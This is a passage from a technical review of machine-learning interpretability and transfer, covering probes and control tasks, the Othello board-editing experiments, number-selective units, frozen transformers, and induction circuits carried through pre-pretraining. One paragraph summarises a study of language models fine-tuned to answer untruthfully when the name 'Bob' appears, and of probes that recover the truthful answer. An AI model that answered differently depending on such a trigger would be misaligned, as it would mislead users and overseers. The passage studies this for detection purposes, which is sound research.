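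Researchers still use the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, presents selectivity as a check on whether a probe's accuracy is meaningful. Some researchers now also design the control around a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers patch it in elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored an average of 0.284 higher than the controls for one model and 0.263 higher for another.

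### Information the task does not need

Even a highly selective probe may read information that the network never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy was 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary data.

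Much of the information about tense came from word representations learned in earlier training on other text. When the researchers started from random word representations instead, accuracy on the ordinary task fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, but it stayed above chance even for networks that had seen only the past tense.

They then tried an artificial task, in which a network judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information, presumably because they had less room for it. Nothing in the training rewards a large network for discarding it.

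This is a serious problem for using probes to show that narrow training produces general abilities. A DNA model receives DNA as input, so a probe may find many properties of DNA in its activations only because the input has them.

### Editing the board in an Othello model

A better way to show that a network uses some information is to change the information and check whether the output changes to match. The standard example involves Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares played, such as D6, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01%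 of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained control. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed every game with a particular opening move from the training data.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe might have computed the board itself. The untrained control partly addresses this objection, since the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25% of the time on a network with random weights. But even if training made the board easy to compute, the network might not have used that information.

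To find out, Li and colleagues paused the network partway through its calculation and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one disc with the opposite colour. They then let the network finish and compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The average number of errors, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones, fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that could never arise in a legal game, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. If the board information had been useless, like the "c" in the strings, editing it would not have produced the right new moves.

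Linear probes had done badly in this study, with error rates above 20%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained network and changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" (discs of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's discs). The accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6%. A disc that is "mine" is black on odd turns and white on even ones, so its colour depends on both whose disc it is and whether the turn is odd or even, and no weighted sum can combine those two facts correctly. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

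The network probably combines several methods to find legal moves, including using its internal board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates this board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often works out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler rules may be enough when few empty squares are left. Even late in the game, though, editing the board changed the network's predictions.

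*MetaOthello* (2026), which studies transformers trained on several variants of Othello, warns that editing every layer at once may push the network harder than necessary. It also found that the probe directions for two variants could be only moderately similar, yet one variant's directions worked about as well as the other's own for editing the other's boards. Comparing only the directions would have underestimated how much the network shared between the two games.

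### Whether the network can use the board for something else

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how networks trained on Othello learn a new task. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks on a small sample of games with these labels. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that learns from the board should give those sequences the same label. It should also often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. The researchers repeated this with many random labellings and scored the networks on both tendencies, with 1 as a perfect score.

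A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game therefore gave the transformer no advantage on either measure, though some other kinds of network improved at treating identical boards alike. The trained networks tended to group boards together if they allowed the same next moves, which is the distinction their original training rewarded.

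This is compatible with the results from editing the board, because the network can use the board to choose legal moves without having a general-purpose board that any new task can draw on. Researchers who analyzed the Othello model found many small rules tied to particular squares. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. The network does not apply the same rule to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. A large enough collection of such rules can track the board accurately without containing a procedure useful for anything else.

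Vafa and colleagues found a more striking failure in a transformer trained on simulated orbits. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, the formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense, and it differed for each sample of solar systems. Several formulas did not include the distance between the planet and its sun.

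These results show that ordinary fine-tuning did not find and reuse the relevant information, but someone who knew about the "mine" and "yours" directions could still work out who has more discs by adding up 64 linear readouts. An adaptation budget should therefore state the method of adaptation and what the person using it knows about the network, as well as the number of examples.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, are more optimistic. They trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models' internal features could be mapped closely onto one another, which they regard as stronger evidence than probes provide that the models learned to represent the board. But similar features in several models could all be unused, or all be useful only for Othello. With the full set of artificial games, fewer than 0.1% of single moves were illegal,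 but the error rate rose to about 3% to 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng has cited the Othello work as support for the idea that language models build models of the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the experiments support only the narrower claim that the network learned a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. Calling the representation a "world model" does not show that the network uses it for other tasks.

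### Number units in trained and untrained networks

In 2019, Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder reported that a network trained only to recognise objects in photographs contained units that responded most strongly to a particular number of dots. This looked like a clear case of a hidden ability produced by training for another purpose. In the University of Tübingen's *number sense arises from the recognition of visible objects*, Nieder said the finding could explain why newborns and untrained animals have a sense of number.

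Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, tested whether the training was necessary. They took AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and randomly shuffled the weights in each of its convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. When they showed it pictures of 1 to 30 dots, number-selective units still appeared. Shuffling preserves the trained network's mixture of large and small weights, so the network was not completely untrained. But according to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, the group's full study in 2021 also found such units in randomly initialised networks.

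Some units respond more as the number of dots increases, and others respond less. Suppose one unit's responses to one, two, three, four and five dots are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and another's are 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. A unit in the next layer that adds the two and subtracts 4 will respond with 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so it looks like a detector for three dots. In a large network with random weights, some units will combine their inputs in roughly this way by chance.

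The units that respond more to more dots may not be counting either. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* that number usually varies with features such as area and density. Holding one feature constant tends to make another vary. For example, if round dots of equal size have a fixed total area, their total edge length grows with the square root of their number, so four dots have twice as much edge as one. Jang and colleagues used three kinds of dot pattern to reduce this problem.

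The untrained control refutes the claim that learning to recognise objects produced number-selective units. But training may still improve how networks represent number in more realistic images. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* reports that trained and untrained versions of AlexNet differ in how patterns across many units carry information about number in photographs. The paper suggests that training teaches the network to separate objects from their background. This is plausible because counting sheep in a field requires distinguishing them from the field, while dots on a blank page are already separate from their background.

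There is less evidence that these units do anything useful. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, removing the units that responded most to empty images specifically impaired judgements of zero. But an object-recognition network has no output for number, so those judgements depend on a readout that researchers add. The experiment shows that the readout needed the units, but leaves open whether the network used them to recognise objects. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* trained an object-recognition network on number itself and found that the units already selective for number were not critical to what it learned. This is evidence against the idea that they were a dormant number sense that training could put to use.

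### Decoding compared with what a model reports

More recent work often compares what a probe can read from a language model with the model's output. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied "capability requirements", meaning what a user's request requires of a model and its tools. They divided requests into eight classes according to whether answering requires outside information, whether it requires calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world, such as by booking a flight. They trained linear probes on 1,600 labelled requests, using the activations of four language models just before each model began to answer.

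On 920 new requests, the probes got all three answers right between 92.5% and 94.8% of the time. When the researchers gave the same models definitions and four examples and asked them to classify the requests in words, the models got 54% to 69% right. Much of this gap could come from the 1,600 training examples, none of which the models saw. Classifiers that used only the text of the requests, with no access to the four models, reached 83% to 86%, and one of them just counted words and pairs of words. The gap alone therefore does not show that the models know things they fail to report.

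The probes' advantage over the text classifiers is better evidence that the activations contain extra information. The advantage was larger for requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions a report titled "Current Stock" but also supplies the figure it asks for. On these requests, the probes scored 58% to 62%, against 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use this information when they choose tools. Their probes also detect what a request requires, not whether the model can do it.

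In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) give a clearer example of a gap between a model's activations and its answers. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. They then trained probes only on "Alice" prompts and tested them on "Bob" prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between the truthful and untruthful settings. We know the models could produce the right answers because they did so for "Alice". Without such a comparison, we can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether the model could have given the answer itself or the probe had learned to compute it from the activations.

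### What positive and negative results justify

We can conclude that training made a property easier to read at a layer if a linear probe for it does well on new inputs, and much better than the same probe on an untrained control. We need an intervention like the one on the Othello board to show that the network uses the property, and a test on a new task to show that it could use the property there.

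If the new task is just to classify inputs by the property in question, however, the frozen network and the probe can already do it together, whether or not the network ever used the information. The probe's training examples and weights are the adaptation budget. Ravichander and colleagues similarly say that probes remain informative if people plan to use a network's representations for other purposes. Somebody who wants to sort requests by whether they need outside information could use Choo and colleagues' probe as it is. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the raw input would show how much the network contributes.

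A failed linear probe shows only that one set of labels did not match a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. The first linear probes on the Othello model failed because they used the wrong labels, black and white, and an auditor who relied on them alone would have wrongly concluded that the model kept no usable record of the board. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that negative results can be more meaningful than positive ones, and in principle this is right, since a network can't use information that its activations don't contain. Powerful nonlinear probes would give stronger evidence of absence, though their successes are less informative because the probes can do so much of the computation themselves.

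## Circuits carried from one kind of data to another by further training

Training a linear probe leaves the network unchanged. People who want a network to perform a new task usually train it further, which is also closer to how a child learns at school. If the old circuits suit the new task, the network should learn it from less data, or with most of its weights frozen.

But a trained network can also learn faster than a new one simply because training has changed the size and spread of its weights. Some starting weights are easier to train from than others, regardless of what they compute. A claim that a network has reused a computation therefore needs evidence against this explanation.

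### Image networks that learn to read

The most literal model of neuronal recycling is an image-recognition network that is then trained to read. *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021), a summary by the French research organisation CEA of work by Hannagan, Dehaene and colleagues, describes an early version. The network learned to identify pictures, then 1,000 written words in varying positions, sizes, fonts and cases. A small set of units came to respond selectively to words, and disabling them harmed reading specifically.

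In some of these networks, only a subset of the units in a late layer connected to the word outputs, to imitate a patch of cortex that already has good connections to language areas. Those networks reproduced the properties of the visual word form area particularly well. This fits the recent emphasis on connections in theories of reading, but the researchers put the wiring in by hand, so the model shows only that such wiring would be enough to produce these properties.

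Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, looked more closely at what the units do. They took a network trained to recognise 1,000 categories of object in photographs and continued its training on the same objects plus 1,000 words. They made seven kinds of reading network this way, five for single languages and two for pairs of languages. They trained control networks for the same length of time on objects alone. In the layer just before the output, the controls had about 4 units that responded more strongly to a given script than to faces and objects, while the reading networks had between 40 and 100. The reading networks recognised between 87% and 96% of words, and their accuracy on objects fell from 36.8% to 36.4%.

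To tell FORM from FROM, a network needs to represent the order of the letters wherever the word appears in the image. Most of the letter-selective units in that late layer responded to a letter at a particular place, counted from the beginning or end of the word. Agrawal and Dehaene traced this back to earlier units that respond to a letter next to a blank space. One such unit responded to a J at the start of a word, and also to a J in the middle if a space was added before it. Later units combine many of these detectors to respond to the letter's place in the word, wherever the word is. A detector of "J after a space" has no obvious use in recognising objects such as dogs and teapots, so the further training probably built much of this circuit, using more general detectors of shapes and edges.

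The tiny loss on objects is consistent with Ciccione and Dehaene's view that recycling need not drive out the old function. However, the researchers kept training the network on objects while it learned words. This is a fair model of a child, who keeps seeing objects, but it leaves open whether the object circuits would have survived without that training.

Every reading network started from the same image-trained one, which is a more serious gap in the evidence for recycling. Without a network that learned to read from random weights, we can't tell whether the earlier training on objects made reading any easier to learn. The researchers also trained the networks heavily on reading, using many labelled words and letting all the weights change.

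### Frozen language models and the learning rate

Freezing the old weights gives a stricter test. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze the attention heads of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, along with its feed-forward parts, which process each position separately. They gave the model a new output layer and a new input layer that could take in bits, pieces of images or amino acids instead of words. They trained only these two layers and some small sets of weights that rescale activations or mark positions. For one image task, this was about 107,000 of the model's 124 million weights, or 0.086%. Information could move between positions only through attention heads trained on text.

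Lu and colleagues tested the frozen model on seven tasks. Two used strings of bits, three required recognising images, and one required predicting how a protein folds. The seventh, ListOps, requires working out nested expressions such as "the maximum of 4, 3 and the minimum of 2 and 3". The frozen model roughly matched transformers with all their weights trained on each task. It scored 38.4% on ListOps, against their 38%, and 12.7% on the protein task, against their 9%. If this had held up, it would have strongly supported premise 4, the claim that people can turn a network's computations to other domains with little effort.

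The comparison was uneven, though. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the frozen model that scored 72.1% had 36 layers, while the fully trained model that scored 70.3% had three. Lu and colleagues also used a single learning rate, 0.001, for nearly all their tasks. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the best rate for a frozen model may be a poor one for a fully trained model.

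Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and chose the best one for each kind of network. The original rate was just below the point where the unfrozen networks' performance collapsed. On CIFAR-10 LRA, a harder version that presents greyscale photographs one pixel at a time, every lower rate they tried reversed the original ranking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best rate.

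| Network | ListOps | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pretrained on text | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Trained from scratch | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Pretrained on text, nothing frozen | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Training from scratch beat the frozen language model by 11.5 points on both ListOps and CIFAR-10, so the claim of parity was wrong. These ListOps scores aren't comparable with the originals because Rothermel and colleagues also repaired the data. The earlier software had cut every problem off after 512 tokens and dropped the closing brackets, which made the long problems impossible to solve. Rothermel and colleagues didn't rerun the bit or protein tasks, so the protein result still rests on the original comparison.

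The evidence still supports a smaller claim, that pretraining on text helped the frozen network on all four tasks. It narrowed the gap between frozen random weights and training from scratch by about 39% on ListOps, 28% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on the pixel-by-pixel version of CIFAR-10. When no weights were frozen, starting from the language model also gave the best score on the pixel-by-pixel version, but made little difference on ListOps and CIFAR-10.

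With a better learning rate, a frozen random network reached 98.0% on handwritten digits, the same accuracy Lu and colleagues had reported for the frozen language model. They had reported only 91.7% for the random network, which made language pretraining look clearly beneficial on this task. A badly tuned control can therefore make an ordinary network appear to have a latent capability.

Some tasks show a much larger gap. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) froze a single layer of Google's Gemma 4 language model and trained new parts around it to control a simulated robot that moves cubes. The system succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 1% when the frozen layer had random weights. The 60% is rough, since it averages three runs with a standard deviation of 46 points, but another layer gave 42% with a standard deviation of 5. The pretrained weights clearly contribute something here,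 but both results are below the 74% of a published method that uses nothing from a language model.

GPT-2 and Gemma 4 both learned from very broad data, and none of these experiments identifies the computation that the new task used.

### How an induction circuit works

To find that out, researchers have to follow a circuit through the change of data. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Survives the Reset*, using small language models with 127 million weights. Their study provides the clearest case so far of a computation that carries over from one kind of training to another.

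Researchers studied pre-pretraining, a short phase of training, often on artificial data, before the main training on language. They call a network that has been through this phase a donor. Some donors trained on English, German or Turkish text. Others trained on English text with every word replaced by its part of speech, or on an artificial language of brackets called Shuffle-Dyck. In Shuffle-Dyck, every bracket that opens must close, but different types may cross, as in "([)]". All the donors then trained on English.

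Between the two phases, the researchers discarded each donor's input layer, output layer and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). A token that stood for "house" during pre-pretraining might stand for "ing" afterwards, and a new random list of numbers would represent it. This reset removes everything tied to particular words, so any remaining benefit has to come from the middle layers.

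The benefit, measured in perplexity, was large at first. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. After 10 million words of the main training, starting from the best English donor gave a perplexity 45% lower than starting from random weights. German and Turkish donors gave reductions of 35% and 37%, so most of the benefit can't have come from knowledge of English. Training first on parts of speech gave a 20% reduction, and training first on brackets gave 11%.

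Much of the head start came from an induction circuit. Suppose again that a text has mentioned "Dr Okafor" and has now reached another "Dr". The circuit works like this:

1. In the first middle layer, layer 0, some attention heads copy each token's identity, and the feed-forward part adds the same constant list of numbers at every position.
2. In a later layer, a previous-token head uses that constant to attend exactly one position back. At "Okafor", it records that the preceding token was "Dr".
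3. When the text reaches the second "Dr", an induction head compares this token with the earlier records and finds a match at "Okafor".
4. The induction head copies "Okafor" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

It may seem odd that a constant could direct a head to the previous token. The explanation lies in how these models represent position. For every token, a head computes a query, which determines what to match, and a key, which other positions' queries match against. The model divides both into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query and key are otherwise the same everywhere, the match between the current token and one that is $\Delta$ positions back depends only on $\Delta$:

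$$\ell(\Delta)=\sum_p A_p\cos(\theta_p\Delta-\varphi_p).$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the speed at which pair $p$ rotates, $A_p$ is its strength, and $\varphi_p$ is an angle that training can adjust. If $\varphi_p=\theta_p$, each term becomes $A_p\cos(\theta_p(\Delta-1))$, which is largest one position back. The fastest pair has $\theta_p=1$, so if its strength is also 1, its term is 1 for the previous token, 0.54 for the one before it and −0.42 for the one before that. The slowest pairs hardly rotate over such distances. The trained head uses them to subtract nearly the same amount at every nearby position, which leaves only the previous token with a positive score.

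This procedure does not depend on what the tokens mean, so the same circuit could, for instance, complete a repeated stretch of DNA. That makes it an obvious candidate explanation for in-context learning in a DNA model.

### Moving the circuit to another network

Researchers can find induction heads by giving a network a sequence of random tokens twice and measuring whether each head, during the repeat, attends to the token that came after the current one the first time. Fittschen and colleagues ran this test throughout the main training. Networks that started from an English or part-of-speech donor had an advantage over the network that started from random weights, and it grew as their induction heads recovered after the reset. The advantage peaked at about 30% for the English donor and 17% for the part-of-speech donor, while the network that started from random weights still had no induction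 heads. It mostly disappeared as that network formed its own, after 15 to 30 million words.

The circuit also kept its location in the network. The researchers trained the same English donor three times with different new input layers and data orders, and the induction heads ended up in nearly the same places each time. The heads common to all three runs were the donor's own. Three runs that started from the same random middle layers had no induction heads in common.

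This could still be a coincidence, because other things change during training too. So the researchers moved the circuit by grafting parts of the English donor into a random network. They then trained that network on 30 million words and measured how much of the donor's full advantage it gained. In a second test, they gave those parts of the donor new random weights and kept the rest. The table shows the percentage of the full advantage in each case.

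| Parts | Grafted into a random network | Replaced with random weights in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14 | 30 |
| Layer 0 and the six circuit heads | 79 | 6 |
| Layer 0 and six other heads | 37 | 28 |
| The six circuit heads only | 15 | 59 |
| Six other heads only | −12 | 97 |

The six circuit heads are two previous-token heads and four induction heads. Transplanting them with layer 0 into a random network gave it 79% of the advantage, and the donor kept only 6% without them. Transplanting the heads alone had little effect because they depend on the constant that layer 0 supplies.

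Other heads from the same layers added 23 points to what layer 0 achieved alone, compared with 65 for the circuit heads. If the donor's weights were merely in a good state for training, the two sets of heads should have worked about equally well. The smaller gain is evidence that something less specific transfers too. The graft also includes all of layer 0, not just the six heads, and makes up about 8% of the model.

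The researchers then built the circuit by hand. They measured the donor's behaviour on random tokens and set some of a random network's weights to produce similar behaviour, without copying any weights from the donor. After training on 30 million words, this network had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a random start, so it gained 102% of the donor's advantage over the random start.

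The hand-built network's head start is the best evidence in the study. The network had never seen any text before the main training, so the head start can't have come from leftover knowledge of language. Its weights also had the same overall scale as random ones and differed only in their arrangement, so a better scale can't explain the result either. However, the researchers copied the positions and many of the measured properties of the donor's heads, so building the circuit would have been much harder without a trained network to study. They also tested the grafts and the hand-built circuit in only one small type of network, after one amount of training.

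The grafts provide limited evidence about narrow training because they came from a network that had learned English and went into networks that would learn English, a small change of domain even with a new vocabulary. The part-of-speech donors are more relevant. They learned from sequences such as "determiner, adjective, noun", with no words, and still formed the circuit and passed it on. This supports premise 3, that narrow data can teach a computation more general than the task. But these sequences keep English word order, and the researchers did not graft circuits from these donors, so the evidence that the circuit caused their advantage is weaker.

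### How long the head start lasts

The English donor's advantage fell to about 1% after 300 million words of the main training, which is within the variation between runs. The network that started from random weights had learned its own induction circuit well before then.

So the value of an old circuit depends on how much new data is available. Inheriting the circuit helps a lot with 10 million words but hardly at all with 300 million, because the network would have learned it from that much data anyway. An auditor therefore has little reason to worry about such a circuit in a domain where data are plentiful. Where data are scarce, a model might work only if it inherits the circuit. An adaptation budget that states the number of examples captures this difference, which is lost in a general statement that a circuit "transfers".

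The ranking of the donors changed too. After 300 million words, models started from the best Shuffle-Dyck donor had 3% lower perplexity than models started from random weights, and they beat models started from the English donor in every run. This Shuffle-Dyck donor had formed no induction heads during pre-pretraining, so it must have passed on something else that lasts longer. Fittschen and colleagues don't identify it, and the result is based on a single donor.

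Pre-pretraining can also do harm. For unknown reasons, models initialized from donors that had seen only a million words of English, German or Turkish had 24% to 51% higher perplexity than randomly initialized models after 10 or 30 million words of the main training.

### Brackets, automata and copied strings

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used data much further from language. Their data came from grids of cells that change step by step, a little like Conway's Game of Life. Each grid has 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states, and a small random neural network computes every cell's next state from its immediate neighbours. Every training sequence comes from a different rule, so the model being trained has to work out the rule from the earlier steps to predict what happens next.

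Pre-pretraining on 164 million tokens of this data lowered perplexity by up to about 6% in most of the experiments on web text, mathematics and code. It also worked better than pre-pretraining on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The effect on reasoning tests was smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, the share that the model solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

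The automata contain no words, but models trained on them had 22 times as many attention heads that could find an earlier match as models with random weights. When Lee and colleagues gave parts of the pre-pretrained model new random weights, performance fell most when they replaced the attention heads. The pre-pretrained model also outperformed a network whose random weights matched some simple statistics of trained weights, which is evidence that it had learned more from the automata than a convenient scale for its weights.

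In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) generated training data with simple algorithms, such as reversing a string or removing repeated symbols. In one experiment, a small transformer first learned to continue sequences of balanced brackets. It then trained on a recall task, in which it saw 30 pairs of symbols and had to produce the partner of a given symbol. It reached 98% accuracy, compared with about 10% for a network that skipped the bracket training. This makes sense because closing a bracket correctly requires finding the one that opened it.

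Their controls help distinguish a transferred computation from weights that are just easier to train. Shuffling the symbols in each training sequence, which keeps the symbols but destroys the pattern, eliminated the benefit. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, sharply reduced accuracy.

An earlier study by the same group shows that the answer can differ between tasks. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that shuffled weights kept almost none of the benefit for recall or addition. They kept part of it for sorting and language modelling, so some of the gain on those two tasks came from the weights having better magnitudes.

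They also found that artificial networks can inherit limits on a new skill from earlier training. A network that had learned to copy strings reached only 18.8% on the recall task. When the researchers kept its attention heads and gave everything else new random weights, it reached 99.0%. The heads contained what recall needed, but the other parts had adapted to copying and interfered. An auditor who had only fine-tuned the whole network would have concluded that learning to copy strings was almost no help with recall.

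Researchers disagree about which part of a network is usually useful to transfer. Lee and colleagues found that keeping the feed-forward parts worsened results on web text. Jiang and colleagues found that transferring only the feed-forward parts worked better than transferring only the attention heads for natural language, but worse for pure code. The two groups used different artificial data, which may fully explain the disagreement, but nobody can yet say in advance which part of a network to reuse.

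*Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) studied the task furthest from language. It tested whether first training a network on brackets and reversed strings helps it predict lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. For these kinds of training, transferring only the attention heads worked at least as well as transferring all the middle layers. Training on cellular automata, which helped most with web text, gave no significant benefit however the researchers transferred the weights.

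### When the gains disappear

According to Fittschen and colleagues, Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that pre-pretraining on brackets let a billion-weight language model reach the same performance with a third less text. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) point out that this figure came from one run. They repeated the method in six European languages, with two tokenizers and four bracket languages, and trained each combination three times with different random seeds.

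For their smallest models, that makes 48 combinations. All three runs improved in 20 of them, all three got worse in 6, and the results were mixed in the other 22. English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations, which gives the original finding some support. One setup, with 128 types of nested bracket and the tokenizer from Meta's Llama models, also helped reliably in the other languages. In most of the remaining combinations, someone who trained each model only once could have concluded either that the method helped or that it hurt.

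In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced one of the original cellular automata experiments and found that pre-pretraining lowered perplexity by 5.4%. They then took the random numbers that represent tokens at the start of training and reduced their standard deviation from 1 to 0.02. This change improved a network without pre-pretraining by 9.0%, and once it was made, pre-pretraining on the automata no longer gave any advantage.

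That complicates Lee and colleagues' argument that their gains weren't an artefact of initialisation. Their control ruled out one kind of better starting weights, but Stern and colleagues found another that worked. No single control of this kind can rule out every set of starting weights that might be easier to train from. The hand-built circuit is valuable evidence because it identifies what the network inherits, so the argument doesn't depend on eliminating all the alternatives. Even so, a better-initialised network might form its own induction circuit sooner, which would make an inherited one less useful.

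Pre-pretraining on automata and brackets still helped when real text was scarce. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, it improved on even the best ordinary network, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. This fits the fading that Fittschen and colleagues saw, although Stern and colleagues didn't trace their gain to any circuit.

In those experiments, the networks given artificial data also got more computation. When total computation was fixed, so that training on automata or brackets left less for text, pre-pretraining never gave better predictions of text than ordinary training did. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, the network learned more from rereading them than from any of the artificial data. There was also no benefit in the largest experiment, which trained a network with 881 million weights on 50 billion tokens. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not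 as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) takes a more favourable view of pre-pretraining in large models, but rejects the explanation that the brackets teach something like grammar.

Stern and colleagues also found that, as soon as the main training began, the models got worse at predicting the automata, brackets or computer code they had just learned. The researchers take this as a sign that the main training gradually overwrites what pre-pretraining taught. They argue against the possibility that a model loses its skill with brackets but keeps a more general circuit, because the models also got worse at code, even though ordinary text still exercises much of the vocabulary that code uses.

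Predicting code takes much more than an induction circuit, so a model could get worse at code while keeping the circuit intact. A model's score on its old data is a poor guide to whether a particular circuit survived, and researchers need to look for the circuit itself. In Fittschen and colleagues' networks, the inherited induction heads stayed in the same places throughout the main training.

Networks seem to need continued practice to keep the old skill. When Stern and colleagues made the artificial data 5% of every batch in the main training, the models kept improving on it. Agrawal and Dehaene's reading networks also kept seeing photographs while they learned words, so their steady accuracy on objects may come as much from that practice as from any natural tendency of recycled circuits to keep their old function.

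## Models tested unchanged on tasks outside their training data

If a model succeeds at a new task after further training, researchers can't be sure whether its old weights already supported the task or the training added what was missing. They can avoid this problem by leaving all the weights unchanged and presenting the task in the model's input. But any worked examples in the prompt also contain information, and a model can sometimes copy most of its answer from them.

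### Python for a model of pre-1931 text

Levine and colleagues trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on pre-1931 text. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of web pages that includes some code. They made pairs like this in a range of sizes and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. In each exercise, the model gets the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, then writes the rest. The prompt also contained a few other Python functions, chosen at random, as examples.

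A model got credit for an exercise if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of getting credit is

$$1-(1-p)^{100},$$

which is already 63% when $p$ is only 1%. This is a sensible way to look for faint abilities, but a model that earns credit may still be very unreliable. Even with such generous scoring, the historical models did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly with scale.

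The most interesting success was a small edit to a program in the prompt. The exercise is to write a decoder for a supplied function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. The encoder computes each new letter's number as `(ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26`. The expression `ord(ch) - ord("a")` numbers the letters from 0 for "a" to 25 for "z", and `% 26` takes the remainder after division by 26, so letters near the end of the alphabet wrap round to the beginning. For example, "x" is number 23. Adding 5 gives 28, the remainder is 2, and "x" becomes "c".

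The decoder that Levine and colleagues got from talkie is the same line with a minus sign before the 5. For "c" it computes 2 − 5 = −3, and the remainder in Python is 23, which is "x" again. In some other languages, such as C, the remainder would be −3, and the decoder would fail for the first five letters of the alphabet. So the answer is correct partly because of a Python convention that talkie probably didn't know.

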